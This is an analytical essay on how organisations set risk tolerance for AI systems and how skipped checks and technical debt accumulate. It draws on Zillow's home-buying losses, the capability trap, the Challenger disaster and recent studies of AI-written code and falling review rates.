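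Bai and Ringov conclude that moderately conservative chief executives adopt 90% less AI than moderately liberal ones. They seem to have multiplied the coefficient of 0.453 by the two-point gap between the groups and read the result as a percentage. Converting the logarithm properly gives a reduction of about 60%, since 1 − e^(−0.906) is 0.60. The two-point gap is also more than six times the sample's standard deviation of 0.31. A chief executive one standard deviation more conservative than another would post about 13% fewer AI adverts.

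Even that smaller effect is uncertain. The method works only if a state's politics influence AI hiring solely through the chief executive. But liberal states such as California and Washington also have large technology industries, where demand for AI staff probably grew faster for other reasons. Bai and Ringov compare each company with itself over time, which removes permanent differences between states but not differences in how fast that demand grew.

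Bai and Ringov also tested the connection with risk more directly, and found that conservatism mattered more for chief executives whose personal wealth depended heavily on the share price, as they had expected. However, the same estimates imply that conservatives post more AI adverts than liberals when their exposure to the share price is even slightly below average, which is hard to reconcile with a general aversion to AI. The gap between conservatives and liberals narrowed in industries with many data breaches. Bai and Ringov think this happened because breaches gave conservatives real information in place of vague worries. The gap might also have narrowed because companies hired machine-learning specialists to improve their security. The results for share-price exposure and data breaches are both significant only at the 10% level.

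Small businesses offer a more direct test because owners can describe their own attitude to risk. In *AI Adoption in Entrepreneurial Firms*, Dixon and Sebesta surveyed 324 self-identified entrepreneurs on Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. Just over half lived in the United Kingdom or the United States, and about a fifth in South Africa. Respondents rated their businesses on seven-point scales, such as one running from a preference for low-risk projects with certain returns to a preference for high-risk projects with a chance of very high returns.

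Respondents who scored one standard deviation higher on risk-taking scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on AI use. Adding risk-taking to a model that already included age, country and other characteristics raised the share of variation in AI use it explained from 13.3% to 20.5%. Risk-taking therefore seems to matter, but most of the variation has other causes.

The measure of AI use is questionable, though. Dixon and Sebesta's only example of a question about "actual use" asks whether people trust AI systems not to disclose their personal information, but someone can trust a system without having used it. The survey also did not specify a type of AI, so one person may have had a chatbot in mind and another a stock-control program. And because respondents rated both their boldness and their use of AI in the same ten-minute questionnaire, some people's tendency to give high scores would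 by itself produce some correlation between the two.

Industry surveys often ask companies directly about their risk tolerance. In one survey of 404 business, IT and security professionals, commissioned by a company that sells risk-management software, 46% described their organisation's tolerance for AI risk as high or very high, and another 42% called it moderate. 78% said their organisation had identified AI as an emerging risk, so at least 24% of respondents must have given both answers. These answers can be consistent, since a company can recognise a risk and decide to take it. But "high" isn't tied to any measure, so it might mean 20 errors a month at one company and 200 at another, possibly without either having written down a number.

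### Buying AI and acting on it

None of these studies measured how much authority organisations gave their AI systems. Suppose one company buys an AI assistant for all of its 500 managers but requires a person to approve everything it suggests. Another has a single program that refunds customers automatically. A survey of AI use would rank the first company higher, although the second has delegated more decisions. Job adverts are also misleading because, as Bai and Ringov acknowledge, the adverts mainly capture AI that a company develops with its own staff. A bank that bought its whole credit system from a supplier might not appear to have adopted AI at all.

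An organisation willing to take more risk can even give its AI system less authority, as the Chinese lender did when it put officers back in charge so that it could take more lending risk. Asking about "risk" in general confuses tolerance for bad loans with tolerance for unsupervised software.

To study the link properly, researchers would need to know the largest sum a system can commit without approval and the share of its recommendations that take effect without review. They could then see whether these figures change when a company gets a new chief executive or revises its risk limits.

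They would also have to find out whether risk tolerance or AI use came first, because an entrepreneur who has done well with AI may start to see herself as a risk-taker. The executives who consulted ChatGPT about Nvidia's share price grew more confident afterwards, which is some evidence that using AI can make people bolder.

Dixon and Sebesta surveyed their entrepreneurs only once, so they can't tell whether boldness leads to AI use or the reverse. Bai and Ringov can be more confident about the direction of cause, because a company's adverts for AI staff in 2015 can't have changed its home state's politics in the previous decade.

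Managers can reasonably accept more risk after good results. If an organisation requires 90% accuracy and a system has been right in 970 of its last 1,000 decisions, a manager has good grounds to let it do more, but her case is weaker if she has only noticed that nothing has gone wrong so far.

### Why tolerance shifts

Managers do not behave as if they had the fixed risk tolerance that the threshold formula assumes. *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (March and Shapira, 1987) drew on interviews with 50 American and Israeli executives and a separate survey of more than 500 in Canada and the United States. The executives paid more attention to how much they could lose than to how likely the loss was. They also distinguished taking risks from gambling, because they believed a good manager could influence the outcome.

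An executive who thinks like this will look at L rather than ask whether p exceeds L/(G + L). A 1% chance of losing 1,000 and a 10% chance of losing 100 have the same expected loss of 10, but she may reject the first and accept the second. This can be sensible if losing 1,000 would close the company. Her belief that she can control the outcome is more dangerous when an AI system makes the decisions, because she may not learn that something is wrong until the system has made several hundred of them.

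March and Shapira found that managers' willingness to take risks depended on where they stood relative to a target. Those behind it tended to take more risk to catch up. Those just ahead became careful, since a loss could put them behind. Managers with a comfortable surplus were freer to experiment, while those close to failure might either gamble or become very cautious.

These findings belong to the *behavioural theory of the firm*, which Cyert and March set out in a 1963 book on how companies really make decisions. In their account, companies search for new solutions when they miss a target, and spare money and staff (*slack*) allow projects that nobody could otherwise justify. Competition enters through the target itself, which depends on what rivals achieve:

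new target = a × old target + b × own result + c × rivals' result

The weights a, b and c add up to 1. Suppose a bank aimed to grow by 10% but grew by only 6%, while its rivals grew by 20%. With weights of 0.5 on its old target, 0.3 on its own growth and 0.2 on its rivals' growth, its new target is 5 + 1.8 + 4 = 10.8%, which is higher than the one it just missed. If its AI system holds back growth by sending too many loans for review, raising the limit for automatic approval will look more attractive than it did a year ago, even though the system is no more accurate. AI companies have moved their own limits under similar pressure.

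Under the theory, companies with more slack and stronger rivals should adopt more AI. Bai and Ringov controlled for both factors, so their data provide a weak check. In their main analysis, slack had no clear relationship with AI hiring. Their index of competition did, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant when they excluded companies that produce AI. Neither result is strong evidence against the theory, because they didn't set out to test it and had no information on how far each company was from its targets.

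### Zillow's home-buying business

The American property website Zillow began buying and reselling homes in 2018. Its algorithms estimated what a home would sell for several months later, and Zillow based its offers to owners on those estimates. It told investors that it aimed to come within two percentage points of breaking even on the average home, which is a measurable risk tolerance.

In the second quarter of 2021, Zillow made about 5.8% per home, well above that range. House prices had risen faster than its algorithms had predicted. The large profit was also a sign that Zillow had been offering too little. That November, the Wall Street Journal reported that so many owners had turned down its offers that it was falling behind its purchasing goals.

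Former employees told the Journal about a campaign called Project Ketchup, a pun on catching up with the rival home-buyer Opendoor. Zillow raised its offers to buy more homes faster. Shareholders who later sued in a federal court in Washington state alleged that managers had added "overlays" to the algorithm's prices to make the offers more attractive, and had restricted pricing analysts' ability to correct them. These accounts are recollections and allegations, and they don't show how much each change cost.

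Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021, compared with 3,805 in the second, and sold only 3,032. Then price growth slowed. In November, Zillow wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million and announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It expected to lose 5% to 7% per home in the final quarter.

Rich Barton, Zillow's chief executive, blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices. That explanation and the one about managers' decisions can both be true. If an algorithm's offer would just break even and a manager adds 3% to it, the company loses 3% on the home even when the forecast is perfect. If the forecast is also 4% too high, the loss is about 7%. Working out how much each contributed would require both the algorithm's original prices and the offers Zillow actually made.

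The case fits the behavioural theory well. Zillow was behind on purchases, had money to spend and trailed a rival. Its profit per home was above its own limits, so managers could see higher offers as a return to the plan. But a single case that people remember because it went badly can't show that these pressures usually lead to losses. Other companies may have loosened their limits for the same reasons and done well.

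Zillow's losses expose a weakness in judging decisions one at a time. If errors in forecasting home prices were independent and typically about 5%, the average error across 1,000 homes would be about 0.16%, because most of the overpayments and underpayments would cancel out. But when the whole market turns, the forecasts are all wrong in the same direction, so the losses on 1,000 homes add up. For much the same reason, the American bank supervisors' April 2026 guidance advises banks to assess the combined risk of models that share data or assumptions. A lender whose system relies on rising incomes has this problem too, since the borrowers whose risk it underestimated may all struggle in the same recession.

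### The price of caution

Zillow lost homes it could have sold at a profit because it offered too little, before it began paying too much. The threshold formula can be used to calculate what such excessive caution costs. With G = 10 and L = 90, a recommendation that is right 92% of the time is worth 10 × 0.92 − 90 × 0.08 = 2. If a company weighs losses double without good reason, its threshold rises to 94.7% and it rejects such recommendations. Declining 300 of them a month costs it 600. Accepting 300 that are right only 88% of the time would also cost 600, but those losses would appear in the accounts, while nobody would see the missed gains.

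Bank supervisors have started to acknowledge that avoiding new technology also carries risks. In December 2025, the OCC warned that investing too little in it could threaten banks' long-term performance, according to regreport.info's *OCC system risk report emphasizes innovation; economic, cyber risks eyed* (2025). FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the FDIC does not want to deter banks from useful tools and has asked how examiners can tell badly managed adoption from controlled experiments.

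Caution about AI can also harm people outside the organisation. If the county in Grimon and Mills's trial had refused to show child-protection teams a risk score, it would have avoided the risk of misusing an algorithm, but more children would probably have been hospitalised with injuries.

A small trial is often a better choice than either full use or refusal. Suppose a company thinks a system is equally likely to be right 95% of the time or 85% of the time. With the same gains and losses, the average accuracy of 90% gives an expected value of zero, so a cautious manager would decline to use the system. But each decision would gain 5 on average if the accuracy is 95%, and lose 5 if it is 85%. A trial of 200 decisions would almost certainly show which it is, because the system would make about 10 errors at 95% accuracy and about 30 at 85%. If the accuracy turned out to be 85%, the company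 could stop after losing about 1,000. At 95%, it could go on to gain 10,000 a month from 2,000 decisions.

The trial risks little in this example because the company can spot errors quickly and stop using the system. A bank may wait a year or more to learn which loans have failed, and by then it could have made thousands of others. It could cap its total lending during the trial and test the system on records from an earlier recession. It would also need to choose the trial conditions carefully. In early 2021, a few months of buying homes in a rising market would have made almost any generous pricing rule look safe.

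## How do shortcuts compound?

After a successful trial, a company can still lose its safeguards gradually. Loan officers stop writing down why they overrode the system, or the employee who tests the model every quarter postpones a test to meet a deadline. Each shortcut saves time and does no visible harm. Software developers have long compared the problems that shortcuts cause later to a debt. Many people now say that this debt compounds, which is true only if old shortcuts make new ones more harmful or more likely.

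### From one program to whole companies

The comparison to debt comes from *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (Cunningham, 1992), a report on a program for managing short-term investments. Cunningham needed to explain to his boss why the programmers kept rewriting code that already worked. In a passage reprinted in Cutter's *Ward Cunningham*, he compares releasing a first version to borrowing money. Doing so speeds up development, but every minute programmers spend on "not-quite-right code" counts as interest until they rewrite it.

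In a later video (transcript on Amara), Cunningham rejected the idea that programmers could write bad code now and tidy it up afterwards. He was describing code that reflected everything they understood at the time, so that they could easily change it when they understood more. If they never put what they learn back into the program, he said, they end up spending all their time on interest. Other programmers use "technical debt" more broadly. Fowler, in *Technical Debt*, asks whether a debt was deliberate and whether it was prudent or reckless.

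*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) extended the idea of technical debt to systems that learn from data. The paper, written by ten Google employees, argued that such systems are quick to build but expensive to maintain, because their behaviour depends on data as well as code. It warned that hidden debt "compounds silently", but it described problems known from experience and did not measure how fast any of them grew. It also acknowledged that no strict measure of technical debt existed, and that a team can keep working quickly for some time before the debt's full cost becomes apparent. Three years later, according to SIGSOFT's *TechDebt '18* (2018), a conference paper was still calling for models that could measure it.

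The advisory company Gartner now applies the idea to whole organisations. Gartner's *The Risks of Ignoring AI Debt* defines *AI debt* as the accumulated cost of decisions that favour short-term gains in AI work over long-term sustainability. It covers seven areas: strategy, value, organisation, people and culture, governance, engineering and data. Gartner claims that AI debt compounds and that organisations that manage it will "mature up to 500% faster", but offers no data for either claim.

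*The Deployment Wall* (Costa, 2026) proposes the term *deployment debt* for the cost of leaving obstacles between a working model and its everyday use, such as scattered data or untrained staff. Costa works for HCLTech, a technology services company, and developed the idea from his own projects. He describes a bank that built a capable compliance assistant in a weekend, then spent nine months and about $2 million trying to connect it to the bank's access rules and old data stores before giving up. He proposes, as a claim for others to test, that an obstacle costs more to remove the later an organisation first deals with it. His chart of compounding costs is only an illustration. Even if the claim is correct, the cost could rise by the same amount at each stage, which would not be compounding.

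| Term | What counts as debt | Basis for the claim that it grows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical debt (Cunningham) | Code that lags behind what its programmers have learned | An analogy from work on one product |
| Hidden technical debt (Sculley and colleagues) | Dependencies and feedback loops around a model | Experience at Google |
| AI debt (Gartner) | Short-term choices in seven areas of AI work | Assertion |
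| Deployment debt (Costa) | Obstacles between a model and its everyday use | An untested proposition |

None of these accounts includes a measured growth rate. Companies do measure what they spend on repairs. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Manage Tech Debt in the AI Era* reports that Accenture studied 1,500 companies and found that those well placed to change typically set aside around 15% of their IT budgets for technical debt. But that figure doesn't show how much debt the companies had or whether it was growing.

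### Accumulation and compounding

A simple model separates a debt that merely piles up from one that compounds:

next month's debt = (1 + r) × debt + new shortcuts − repairs

Debt is the number of hours it would take to put everything right, and r is the rate at which existing debt grows each month. Suppose a bank's officers override its system 120 times a month and stop spending five minutes on recording each reason. They skip 10 hours of work a month. If the bank makes no repairs, the debt grows as follows:

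| Months | Debt if r = 0 | Debt if r = 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 60 hours | 68 hours |
| 12 | 120 hours | 159 hours |
| 24 | 240 hours | 445 hours |
| 36 | 360 hours | 958 hours |

The 5% is an assumption. At 1%, the debt after 24 months would be about 270 hours, which is hard to distinguish from the 240 hours without compounding because the hours are estimates. The debt could also reach about 445 hours with r at zero if the bank got busier and the amount of skipped work rose steadily from 10 to about 27 hours a month, so a total of that size wouldn't prove that the debt had compounded.

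To show that r is positive, the bank could compare the cost of repairing old and recent shortcuts of the same kind. It could also check whether teams with more unrepaired shortcuts later take more new ones than equally busy teams with fewer.

The value of r matters most when the bank starts making repairs. If r is zero and new shortcuts stay at 10 hours a month, 20 hours of monthly repairs will eventually clear a debt of any size. If r is 5%, the same repairs will clear the debt only if it is below 200 hours, because at 200 hours growth and new shortcuts together add 20 hours a month. The debt passes 200 hours in month 15. If the bank starts repairs after that, the debt will keep growing unless the bank does more than 20 hours of repairs a month.

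### What could make r positive

Unrecorded reasons get harder to reconstruct over time. The day after a loan officer lends to a bakery, she can explain in five minutes that the owner showed her a contract to supply a hotel. A year later, she has to reread the file. If she has left the bank, a colleague has to ask the owner or guess. Whoever reviews the bakery's next application also lacks the explanation, so the review takes longer and is more tempting to skip.

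Unchecked outputs can also become the data for later decisions. In what Sculley and colleagues call a *direct feedback loop*, a model influences which data it will later learn from. A lender's model does this whenever it refuses a loan, because a refused loan leaves no repayment record. In a *hidden feedback loop*, two systems influence each other through the outside world. For example, the bank's system might cut the bakery's credit line, so the bakery pays its flour supplier late. The supplier's system reports the late payment, and the bank's system counts the report as new evidence that the bakery is risky. Sculley and colleagues suggest making some choices at random or keeping part of the data free of the model's influence, but a bank in a hurry may skip these measures too.

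The same thing can happen with text. If a language model misstates the bakery's turnover in a summary that nobody checks, the next officer may copy the figure into a report, and a later reviewer may treat the two documents as independent evidence that the figure is right.

Shortcuts may also compound because fewer people can do the task without the system. Field evidence is needed to show how quickly people lose such skills. If ten officers share 100 hours of checking a month and five leave without trained replacements, the rest have to do 20 hours each instead of 10. That leaves them less time to train newcomers and more reason to skip checks.

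Finally, new processes depend on unchecked ones. Suppose the bank's model overstates the risk of lending to cafés by five percentage points. Instead of fixing it, a team adds a second model that subtracts five points for cafés. If somebody later corrects the first model, a café with a true risk of 22% gets a score of 17%, and the bank approves a loan it should have rejected under its 20% cut-off. Sculley and colleagues call these chains *correction cascades* and warn of an "improvement deadlock", in which fixing one part makes the whole system worse. The danger is greater if another department has been using the score without telling the people who maintain the model.

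Testing can also grow faster than the number of processes. Five processes that might affect one another form 10 pairs to test, and ten processes form 45. Sculley and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. The accident shows how much forgotten code can cost, but not that the expected cost had been growing every month.

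### The capability trap

A bank could prevent much of this by making repairs early. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, explain why managers may put them off even when they know that repairs are worthwhile. In their account, output depends on how much time people spend working and on the *capability* of the process, meaning how much usable work an hour produces. Capability wears away without upkeep, and this can create a loop:

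1. Output falls short of a target, so managers put pressure on staff.
2. Staff work harder. When they have no more time to give, they skip maintenance, training and documentation.
3. Output rises immediately, because the skipped hours go into production and capability hasn't fallen yet.
4. Capability declines, and output falls with it.
5. The shortfall returns, and managers apply more pressure.

Repenning and Sterman call this the *capability trap*. Suppose a loan reviewer works 40 hours a week and spends four of them on upkeep, such as testing the model and updating instructions. At two files an hour, she handles 72 files a week. When the bank raises her target to 80, she drops the upkeep and meets the new target immediately. If the neglect slows her by 2% a month, she still handles slightly more than 72 files a week after five months, but only about 71 after six. Going back to four hours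 of upkeep then would cut her output to about 64 before anything improved.

The loop can also run in the other direction. If a better process frees some of the reviewer's time and she spends it on further improvements, capability keeps rising. But in most of the organisations Repenning and Sterman studied, cost and schedule pressures took that time away.

Cutting upkeep can look harmless at first. If a team fixes 12 faults a month while eight new ones appear, it can cut back to nine fixes and the number of faults will still fall. The team may conclude that it was doing too much and cut back to seven, and faults will then begin to accumulate.

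### Why managers misread the cause

When output falls, managers have to decide whether the process or the staff are at fault. They can see an employee missing her target today, but not the effects of a test that somebody skipped last spring. They are therefore likely to blame the employee, and later events will often seem to confirm their judgement.

In Repenning and Sterman's example, a company needs six more hours of productive work per person each week, and managers demand more effort. Employees find two hours by taking fewer breaks and the other four by cutting training and improvement work. The managers see a gain of six hours and credit it all to greater effort, so they overestimate the effect of their pressure threefold. When output later declines, they assume that people are slacking again.

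Employees can strengthen this belief by hiding what they have skipped. Engineers at one company called their weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone concealed problems, hoping a colleague's would be discovered first. If managers discover the concealment, they have a real reason to distrust people and start monitoring them more closely, which takes up more time. Companies also tend to promote people who rescue failing projects over those who prevent the failures.

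A bank could misjudge an AI system in a similar way. If it raises the reviewer's target from 72 files to 100 when it introduces the system, she may meet the target partly because the system saves time and partly because she has stopped testing it. Managers who credit the system with the whole gain may raise the target again.

The main field study behind the theory is *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (Repenning and Sterman, 2002). It covers two improvement programmes at a division of an American carmaker and draws on 64 interviews with 56 people, company records and observation. One programme required engineers to add reusable designs to a shared library. Engineers skipped this work to meet their deadlines, and the library stayed too bare to save anyone much time. Managers blamed poor discipline, while the engineers said they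 had never had enough hours.

The division's other programme, which aimed to speed up manufacturing, was a great success. Many managers attributed this to no longer blaming workers for problems in the process. The same executive led both programmes, so a difference in leader can't explain the difference in results. But he launched the successful one soon after joining from an electronics company, so the study doesn't show whether a company can escape the trap under its existing leaders.

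Repenning and Sterman picked these programmes because one had clearly succeeded and the other had not, and most of the evidence is people's recollections. They report the same pattern in more than a dozen case studies across several industries, and their simulations show that the loop can produce it. But neither the cases nor the simulations show how often companies fall into the trap. A later paper, *The Capability Trap*, applies the idea to child abuse, a fatal bridge collapse and American health care. The loop may be that common, or people may find it easily when they look back at a failure.

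### When a breach becomes the standard

People in the capability trap usually know they are missing a target, but standards can also slip while everyone believes they are still meeting them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this the *normalisation of deviance*, an idea she developed by studying the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

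Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that Vaughan found NASA had consistently followed its own decision-making procedures, although she had expected to find managers breaking rules. Hot gas had been damaging the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets for years. After each flight, engineers examined the seals and tried to fix the problem. The shuttle kept returning safely, so NASA came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Before the final launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters advised against flying below 53°F (12°C), but they lacked the data to convince managers. The temperature at launch was 36°F (2°C).

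In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why the earlier damage had not alarmed people. Some warnings were mixed, because a flight with little or no damage followed one with more. Others were weak, because they arose in such unusual conditions that nobody expected a repeat. The rest became routine, and people began to see frequent damage as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted. NASA did stop flights to repair obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but its schedule left no time to thoroughly study a problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

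Senior reviewers did not correct the mistake, because they relied on the project engineers for their information. Vaughan calls this *structural secrecy*, since the organisation's structure hid the seriousness of the problem without anyone trying to conceal it. A bank's board is in a similar position when the team that runs the AI system sends it a monthly report of "no incidents".

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) found the same process in the loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, after foam from its fuel tank damaged a wing. Foam may have come off on every previous mission.

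The shuttle had flown 24 times without disaster before Challenger's last launch, which was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. If every flight had carried a 5% risk of disaster, there would still have been a 29% chance of 24 safe flights in a row. Even a risk of about 12% per flight would be hard to rule out from that record alone.

Risk tolerance can drift in the same way. Suppose a bank's limit is 20 uncorrected errors a month and a team makes 22. Nothing serious happens, so people start to regard 22 as normal. If the number they tolerate keeps growing by 10% a month, it will reach about 43 after eight months, although no single increase was larger than four and the written limit is still 20. If a board deliberately raised the limit, somebody could at least weigh the gains against the risks, but this drift involves no decision that anyone could challenge.

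This drift also hides how many shortcuts have built up. Once officers stop thinking of leaving a file unread as a shortcut, they stop reporting it, so the bank's count of new shortcuts may fall while the real number rises.

Relaxing a standard can still be sensible if somebody has checked the results rather than just noticed that nothing went wrong. Vaughan studied disasters, and few people investigate an organisation that relaxed a rule without consequences, so her work can't show how often drift leads to harm. A bank could guard against drift with little effort by comparing each month's errors with the original limit as well as with the previous month's.

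### Where the debt metaphor fails

Skipped checks can accumulate without the records and limits that apply to a bank's borrowing. A bank knows how much it owes, to whom and at what rate, and its lenders can refuse further credit or demand repayment when the total gets too high. The person who takes a shortcut may also avoid the consequences. For example, an officer who leaves no record of her reasons can move to another branch, and her successor then has to spend time working them out.

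The size of the debt is also usually unknown. Hammant (2017), in *Tech Debt*, points out that a program can contain hundreds of small "loans" that its developers lack the skill or tools to recognise. Some shortcuts may never cost anything. *Technical debt in software engineering* describes a definition that covers both actual liabilities and contingent ones, which arise only if some event occurs. If skipping a test creates a 1% chance of losing $1 million, the expected cost is $10,000, but the bank will probably pay nothing. Because it pays no monthly interest, it also gets no regular reminder of the risk.

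The word "debt" can also mislead managers. *Unintended associations of the technical debt metaphor* (2017) observes that technologists dislike technical debt because it makes their work harder, while managers think of financial debt as a useful tool. Gartner encourages the managers' view by recommending "sustainable debt, not zero debt". That may be good advice, but a company can't tell whether its debt is sustainable without some idea of its size and of r.

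Some debts disappear by themselves. A bank that retires a model, for example, may never need the model's missing documentation. In the formula, this makes r negative. If 5% of the debt lapsed every month as the bank replaced old systems, the total would never rise above 200 hours, even with 10 hours of new shortcuts a month. Better technology can also reduce the work that repairs take. If a language model could draft the missing override reasons from emails and meeting notes, 445 hours of work might shrink to 45, and the bank would have been right to wait.

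However, a language model can't recover a reason that nobody wrote down, and it might invent a plausible one. The bank may also need those reasons to judge whether a new model is better than the old one. If so, replacing the old model won't cancel the debt.

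## Do shortcuts in AI-enabled organisations build up in practice?

Programming is the best place to look for shortcuts that lead to more shortcuts, because software companies' systems log every change to a program, who checked it and whether somebody later undid it. Few banks could say how often their officers failed to record the reason for an override, let alone whether each omission made the next one more likely.

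### Twice the changes, a third of them unreviewed

A programmer who wants to change a shared program submits a *pull request*, and a colleague normally reviews it before merging it into the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target for engineers to use AI to merge twice as many pull requests each within twelve months. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

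The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

The company did not have twice as many people to check the work. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives a rough idea of where the extra work went:

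| For every 100 pull requests before the target | Before | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers therefore commented on more changes than before, but the number that nobody looked at rose about ninefold.

Whether these unreviewed changes are shortcuts depends on what replaced the reviewers. The share of pull requests that software reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. If the software finds as many faults as a hurried colleague would, the company has given up little. Anthropic's classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than its human testers did, but those commands were obviously dangerous, and a clumsy design is harder to recognise than an obviously dangerous command. He and colleagues note that researchers have only begun to evaluate automated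 reviewers. People who review code also learn how the program works, and the company loses that benefit even if the software catches every fault.

The available measures of quality changed little. Developers merged 91% of pull requests at the start and 85% at the end, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

The merge rate is weak evidence because the company had started to approve some changes automatically. Reversals are more informative, but they mostly capture faults that somebody notices soon and can easily undo. Badly organised code may never cause a reversal but still turn a one-day job next year into a two-day job. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and how easy the code is to maintain, so flat rates cannot rule out a growing debt.

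A rise in bug fixes might be an early sign that shortcuts are building up. He and colleagues estimate that once developers were using AI as heavily as they did in April 2026, they submitted 2.6 times as many bug fixes, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The researchers could not tell whether the fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, the developer who submitted it was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the company's code. But that test would miss any fault that takes months to appear or that a colleague fixes.

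The company was also unusually favourable to AI, with no limit on developers' spending on it. Developers chose when to start using the tools, so the study can't show how much of the doubling AI caused. He and colleagues prefer an estimate of about a 46% increase, because it excludes changes that affected everyone in the same month.

Studies suggest that other organisations are also losing review, though unevenly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for those with traces of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Contributors classed as "fleet operators" had review rates below 30%, but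 their rates were already about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use. Colleagues therefore rarely checked some of these contributors' work even before they had agents.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that when a person working with AI submitted a pull request to an open-source project, developers usually closed it without explicit review. Contributions from people with little responsibility for the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, although one would expect projects to check newcomers' work more carefully.

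### Written, shipped and used

Unchecked code can't do much harm if nobody uses it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. Autocomplete raised coding activity by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%.

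Much less of this reached users. According to MIT Sloan, the developers started 50% more projects and made 30% more releases. LeadDev's *AI isn’t making developers more productive* (2026) puts the increase in releases at 20%, and neither article explains the difference. Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps in four app marketplaces but no increase in total use.

They attribute the gap to human bottlenecks, and estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25. An elasticity that low means that more of one can hardly make up for a lack of the other. In a standard formula with equal weights, output is

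(0.5 × AI-assisted work⁻³ + 0.5 × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

where the exponent −3 comes from 1 − 1/0.25. If AI-assisted work rises by 180% and human work stays the same, output rises by about 24%. Even unlimited AI-assisted work would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption, but the example shows why a company that triples its code without adding people to test, approve and explain it may release only slightly more.

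A company in that position can release more by hiring people for the stages that AI hasn't accelerated, or by skipping some of those stages. Demirer and colleagues' results show a reason to take shortcuts, but they don't show that companies took them or that unreleased code became a burden. Some of that code may have been experiments that developers abandoned with no later consequences.

### Interest on messy code

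Anderson, Parker and Tan (2025) argue in *The Hidden Costs of Coding With Generative AI* that using AI-generated code is often like borrowing at a much higher interest rate. They interviewed people in software development, from junior programmers to chief information officers, and combined the interviews with trade reports and an economic model. One developer described a loop much like the capability trap: "No one fixes the technical debt, which then causes more fires".

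The article contains no measured interest rate. Its figures come from other people's work, including an analysis in which GitClear, a software analytics company, found an eightfold increase in duplicated blocks of code between 2020 and 2024. Duplicated code is plausibly a form of debt, because a programmer who later finds a fault has to fix every copy, but the increase doesn't show how often anyone had to do that. The article also gives examples of disasters, such as Southwest Airlines' cancelled flights in 2022, but doesn't attribute any of them to AI-written code.

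Anderson and colleagues expect AI to do the most damage in old programs, whose peculiarities it can't see, and when inexperienced developers use it. Results from the 2× company give some indirect support for the concern about old programs. Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase not statistically different from zero. AI therefore helped less with old code, but these results don't show that it left more technical debt there.

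*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring how much shortcuts slow later work. It matched 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI coding assistant, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that hadn't. Developers on the Cursor projects added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but the gain had disappeared after two months.

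Two measures of code quality got worse and stayed worse. Warnings from software that scans code for likely problems rose by about 30%, and code complexity by about 42%. Part of this was because the programs got bigger, but complexity still rose by about 9% compared with similar projects that had grown in the same way without Cursor.

The researchers then tested whether projects with more complex code or more warnings slowed down afterwards. Their coefficients imply that doubling a project's complexity reduces the lines its developers add in the next month by about 39%, and doubling the warnings reduces them by about 33%. (The article reports 64.5% and 50.3%, but its coefficients are −0.718 and −0.588 on a logarithmic scale, and 2^−0.718 is 0.61.) By the same coefficient, a 42% rise in complexity would reduce the lines added in the next month by about 22%.

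This is interest in Cunningham's sense, because existing debt slows the next piece of work, but it doesn't necessarily compound. The Cursor study by He and colleagues describes a self-reinforcing cycle. However, developers who slow down also add less code, and program size was the main driver of warnings and complexity in the data, so the cycle should weaken on its own. It would reinforce itself if developers skipped tests or clean-up work to catch up, but the study did not observe whether they did.

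The researchers also doubt that debt alone explains why the early gains vanished. Complexity would have had to rise by about 300% to cancel them out, but it rose by 42%. Many developers may have tried Cursor, become frustrated and stopped using it.

The projects were mostly small, with a median of three contributors, and they used AI models that are now old. Scanner warnings aren't necessarily faults, and a more complex program may do more useful things. In the 2× company, with later models and unlimited budgets, the gain in output grew over nine months instead of fading after two months. A company with paid staff may be better at keeping its code in order, or the debt may take longer to slow it down. The company study didn't measure complexity or warnings, so the published data can't show which explanation is right.

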